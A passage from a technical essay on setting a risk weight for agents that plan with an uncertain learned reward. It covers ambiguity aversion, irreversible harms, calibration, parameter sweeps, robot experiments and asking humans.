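But a designer who can put numbers on $p$ and $e$ should put them in the posterior. The mean of B then falls below 1.0, and even a risk-neutral robot takes A. A risk weight should cover only the remaining error, which designers expect but can't trace to particular options. They may know from experience that the model overrates options, especially when σ is large, without knowing which ones. If the average overestimate is $b\sigma$, the corrected mean is $\mu - b\sigma$, so the agent should use $k=-b$. The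 corrected means of A and B are equal when $b = 0.2/(0.6-0.1) = 0.4$.

This is probably the best justification for a negative $k$, and it depends on whether unfamiliar options turn out worse than the model predicts, which can be checked. If they turn out better, $b$ is negative and the same argument justifies a bonus.

### Ambiguity aversion

Another reply rejects the independence axiom. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, start from a thought experiment by Ellsberg. One urn holds 50 black and 50 red balls, and a second holds 100 black and red balls in unknown proportions. You win $100 if you guess the colour of a ball drawn from one of them. People tend to be indifferent between the colours but prefer to bet on the first urn. No probability for the second urn explains this, because black and red can't both be less than 50% likely.

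Gilboa and Schmeidler suggest that people have too little information about the second urn to form a single prior, so they consider a set of priors and judge each bet by its lowest expected utility over the set. If the set allows anything from 30 to 70 black balls, and utility is proportional to money, either bet on the second urn is worth $30.

Their theorem identifies which preferences have this form. It requires the independence axiom to hold only when the third option, h, is a constant, meaning its value doesn't depend on the unknown facts. It adds an axiom of uncertainty aversion, which states that a mixture of two equally good options is never worse than either. Together with three standard axioms, these imply that a person maximises the lowest expected utility over some convex set of priors.

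The cautious score for a whole route fits this rule. If $d$ is the vector of expected visits and Σ the covariance matrix of the rewards,

$$\min_{m}\; m^\top d \;=\; \mu^\top d - |k|\sqrt{d^\top\Sigma\, d}$$

where the minimum is over all mean reward vectors $m$ with $(m-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(m-\mu)\le k^2$. The robot acts as if the true mean could lie anywhere in an ellipsoid around its estimate, and $|k|$ sets the ellipsoid's size. CVaR and the minimum over sampled reward functions also fit the rule. A penalty on σ can break one of the standard axioms when the posterior isn't Gaussian, as when it rejected a route that could never do worse than the alternative.

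So a negative $k$ needn't be irrational. But a set containing one prior also satisfies the axioms, and gives $k=0$. The theorem describes how to recover the set from a person's choices but doesn't determine how large it should be. A robot has no preferences of its own, so the relevant aversion is presumably that of the people who bear the consequences.

Ambiguity aversion also goes wrong when an agent applies it to each choice in isolation. Someone who holds a bet on black and a bet on red from the second urn is certain to win $100. But if they value each bet separately at $30, they would accept $61 for the pair. A robot makes the same mistake if it sacrifices expected reward for caution in each of a hundred parks separately, when the errors largely cancel out across parks.

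### Errors that cannot be undone

Some mistakes end the chance to do better later. Suppose a robot has ten crossings to make, and a familiar route is known to be worth 1. A new route is worth 1.2 with probability 0.8 and 0.5 with probability 0.2, so its mean is 1.06. The robot learns the new route's actual value after taking it once.

If the robot can go back to the familiar route after a bad result, trying the new one earns 11.5 on average, compared with 10 for always taking the familiar route. If in the bad case the robot's weight also breaks a water main and closes the park, all later crossings are worth 0, and trying the new route earns 9.7 on average.

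A planner that scores each crossing separately by its mean takes the new route in both cases, which is a mistake when the main can break. Because the new route has the same σ in both cases, any $k$ below about −0.21 would keep the planner on the familiar route in both, forgoing 1.5 in the harmless one. A risk-neutral planner that counts the crossings lost when the main breaks chooses correctly in both cases.

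Irreversibility is therefore mainly a reason to include lost opportunities in the reward and to plan far enough ahead. But designers can't list every irreversible harm, and a penalty on σ is a crude substitute for the ones they miss. Too much caution is also easier to correct than too little, because people can make a robot less cautious later but can't restore what it has destroyed. Rigter similarly suggests that passengers and regulators may find it more convincing that a self-driving car acts conservatively in unlikely situations than that it usually avoids crashes, even if it is slower as a result.

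### Choosing a value

The simplest method is to choose a quantile. Someone must name an acceptable chance that the reward falls below the score, and the posterior must have the right shape. For a Gaussian, a 5% chance gives $k=-1.645$. With the σ's of routes A and B, the robot would then refuse B unless its mean were at least 0.82 higher than A's. Choosing 5% by convention does not show that the protection is worth giving up that much mean reward.

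For language models, Hahami and colleagues tie the penalty to the KL coefficient τ, which needs no extra tuning but assumes a Gaussian posterior with an accurate σ. Under their variance penalty, $\sigma^2/(2\tau)$, the robot switches from B to A once τ falls below about 0.88. A developer who lowers τ to let the model move further from its starting point also makes it more pessimistic. Their alternative, using $c\tau$ in the penalty, lets the developer adjust pessimism separately but requires choosing $c$.

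If the reported σ is half its proper size, the variance and the penalty are both a quarter of what they should be. Hahami and colleagues suggest that a freely tuned weight may have been compensating for such errors, and that calibration becomes essential once the formula fixes the weight.

Held-out calibration measures the errors directly. It needs trusted ratings, on the same scale as the reward, for items the model hasn't seen. For each item, compute

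$$z = \frac{\text{trusted rating}-\mu}{\sigma}$$

If the model is calibrated and the ratings are nearly free of noise, $z$ has a mean near 0 and a standard deviation near 1. A standard deviation of 2 means that σ should be twice as large. The $z$ values also give a risk weight without assuming a Gaussian. If the tenth-lowest $z$ among 200 items is −2.6, a weight of $k=-2.6$ gives a score that the trusted rating meets or exceeds for about 95% of these items. To estimate the bias $b$ from the earlier argument, one would instead fit a line to the overestimates against σ.

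The test items should include some that the planner selected, because a model with a wrong prior can have an average error of zero on randomly chosen options and still overrate the ones the planner selects. The main weakness of these tests is that results on familiar items show little about how accurate the model is on unfamiliar ones.

A sweep runs the planner with several values of $k$ and keeps the one that does best on trusted evaluations. It requires no theory of what σ means, and it measures the behaviour people care about. But each value must be evaluated separately, and it takes about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing a harm that occurs once in 1,000 runs. The chosen weight also may not transfer to other tasks, since the best settings of BROIL's trade-off differed widely between tasks.

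A sweep is also subject to the optimiser's curse. If ten values of $k$ are equally good and each evaluation has a standard error of 0.1, the one that scores best will look about 0.15 better than it is. Evaluating that value again on fresh cases removes this bias.

None of these methods works if σ is too small where the model is wrong. Suppose the model lacks a feature that matters, so it reports a mean of 1.5 and a σ of 0.05 for a third route, D, that is really worth −6.

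| Risk weight $k$ | Score of A | Score of B | Score of D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| −1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1.45 |
| −10 | 0.0 | −4.8 | 1.0 |

The robot takes D at every negative $k$, and D's lead over A grows from 0.5 to 1.0 as the penalty rises. A heavier penalty favours whatever the model is most confident about, even when the model is wrong. Setting $k$ from a quantile or tying it to τ would not reveal this problem, and calibration would reveal it only if the held-out items included routes like D. A sweep that included D would show the harm at every negative $k$, so the designer would at least know to look for a cause other than the choice of $k$, such as a missing feature.

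### Changing the weight

The right $k$ can change as an agent operates. A positive $k$ is useful while feedback is easy to get and can improve later choices, and GP-UCB raises its weight on uncertainty as rounds pass. Once feedback stops, this reason for a positive $k$ no longer applies.

Risk-seeking exploration during training can reduce the reward a robot loses by planning cautiously later. At $k=-1$, route A scores 0.9 and route B scores 0.6. Suppose the robot tries B four times during training and gets ratings with a noise variance of 0.36. Its σ for B falls from 0.6 to 0.27. If the mean is still 1.2, B now scores 0.93, so the cautious robot chooses it over A.

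Kuindersma, Grupen and Barto (2013), in *Variable Risk Control via Stochastic Optimization*, adjusted the weight on uncertainty at run time on a real robot, the uBot-5, which is 60 cm tall, balances on two wheels and has two arms. A 3.3 kg mass swung into the robot hard enough that the wheels alone couldn't keep it upright, so it had to learn arm movements that helped it balance. A Gaussian process learned both the average cost of each movement and how much that cost varied from 45 attempts, which totalled about two and a half minutes of experience.

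The robot could then choose the movement that minimised $\text{mean cost}+\kappa s$, where $s$ is the predicted standard deviation of the cost. A positive κ makes it cautious, which is the opposite sign convention from $k$. After a change in κ, the robot can search the learned model again without making new attempts. Kuindersma and colleagues tested four values ten times each. The movements for κ = 2 and κ = 0 performed almost identically. At κ = −1.5, the robot moved its arms very little, which saved energy but made the result depend more on how it was standing when the mass hit. At κ = −2, it failed to stay upright about half the time. The variance of some movements was so large that it dominated the score, and the robot picked one with a poor average.

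After the robot had learned to lift a partly filled 1 kg bottle in 30 attempts, the researchers also increased the penalty on wheel movement, as if the robot had less space, and recalculated the cost of the recorded attempts. With no further practice, the robot's lifts varied significantly less in cost under a cautious setting than under the neutral one, and the average cost was similar. Each setting was tested in five trials.

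The risk in these experiments is mostly aleatoric. The same arm movement sometimes worked and sometimes failed, and more practice wouldn't have changed that. The predicted variance also includes some uncertainty about the average cost, but the method doesn't penalise that uncertainty separately. The experiments therefore show that an agent can learn once and change its attitude to risk later, but they don't test caution about a learned reward. Kuindersma and colleagues describe choosing the risk sensitivity for a task as an important open problem.

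A system with a learned reward can copy the design by storing μ and σ separately. When $k$ changes, a robot then only has to plan again. In best-of-n sampling, a developer could use a different $k$ for each prompt, such as a more cautious one for medical questions. A language model trained by reinforcement learning has the old $k$ built into its behaviour, so it would need more training.

### Asking instead of penalising

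A risk weight can only choose between A and B as the robot currently understands them. A person who knows the routes can change that understanding. If B's advantage over A has a Gaussian posterior with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, a perfect answer raises the expected reward, compared with always taking B, by

$$s\,f(m/s) - m\,\Phi(-m/s)$$

where $f$ and Φ are the standard normal density and cumulative distribution function. Here $m$ is 0.2 and $s$ is 0.61, so the answer is worth 0.16. Asking beats every $k$ if it costs less than that, since the best any $k$ can do is to pick B. If the answer is good for ten crossings, it is worth 1.56. A person whose judgement of the difference has an error with a standard deviation of 0.6 is still worth asking for a single crossing at a cost below 0.09.

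A high σ alone is a poor reason to ask. Suppose A is known to be worth 1 and another route has a mean of −3 and a σ of 1. That route is much more uncertain than B, but by the same formula an answer about it is worth less than 0.00001, because it would almost never change the choice. The robot should ask when options are close and uncertain, or when a mistake would be very bad and the robot can wait.

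Rigter's thesis includes a method for deciding when to request a human demonstration, based on uncertainty about how well the current policy will perform. Like a penalty, any such rule misses errors made when the estimated uncertainty is low. The robot won't ask about route D, for example, because its σ is only 0.05. Random checks can find these errors, but slowly. If 1% of decisions contain such an error and people check a random 1% of decisions, they will find about one error per 10,000 decisions.

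Designers can also ask people how much risk they are willing to take. Rigter describes an aggressive medical treatment that has the best outcome for most patients but harms a few, and suggests letting each patient decide whether to accept it. More data about which outcomes the patient prefers would not remove the risk of harm. The patient's answer can be used to set how much risk the planner takes, which cannot be determined from the posterior or a calibration test.
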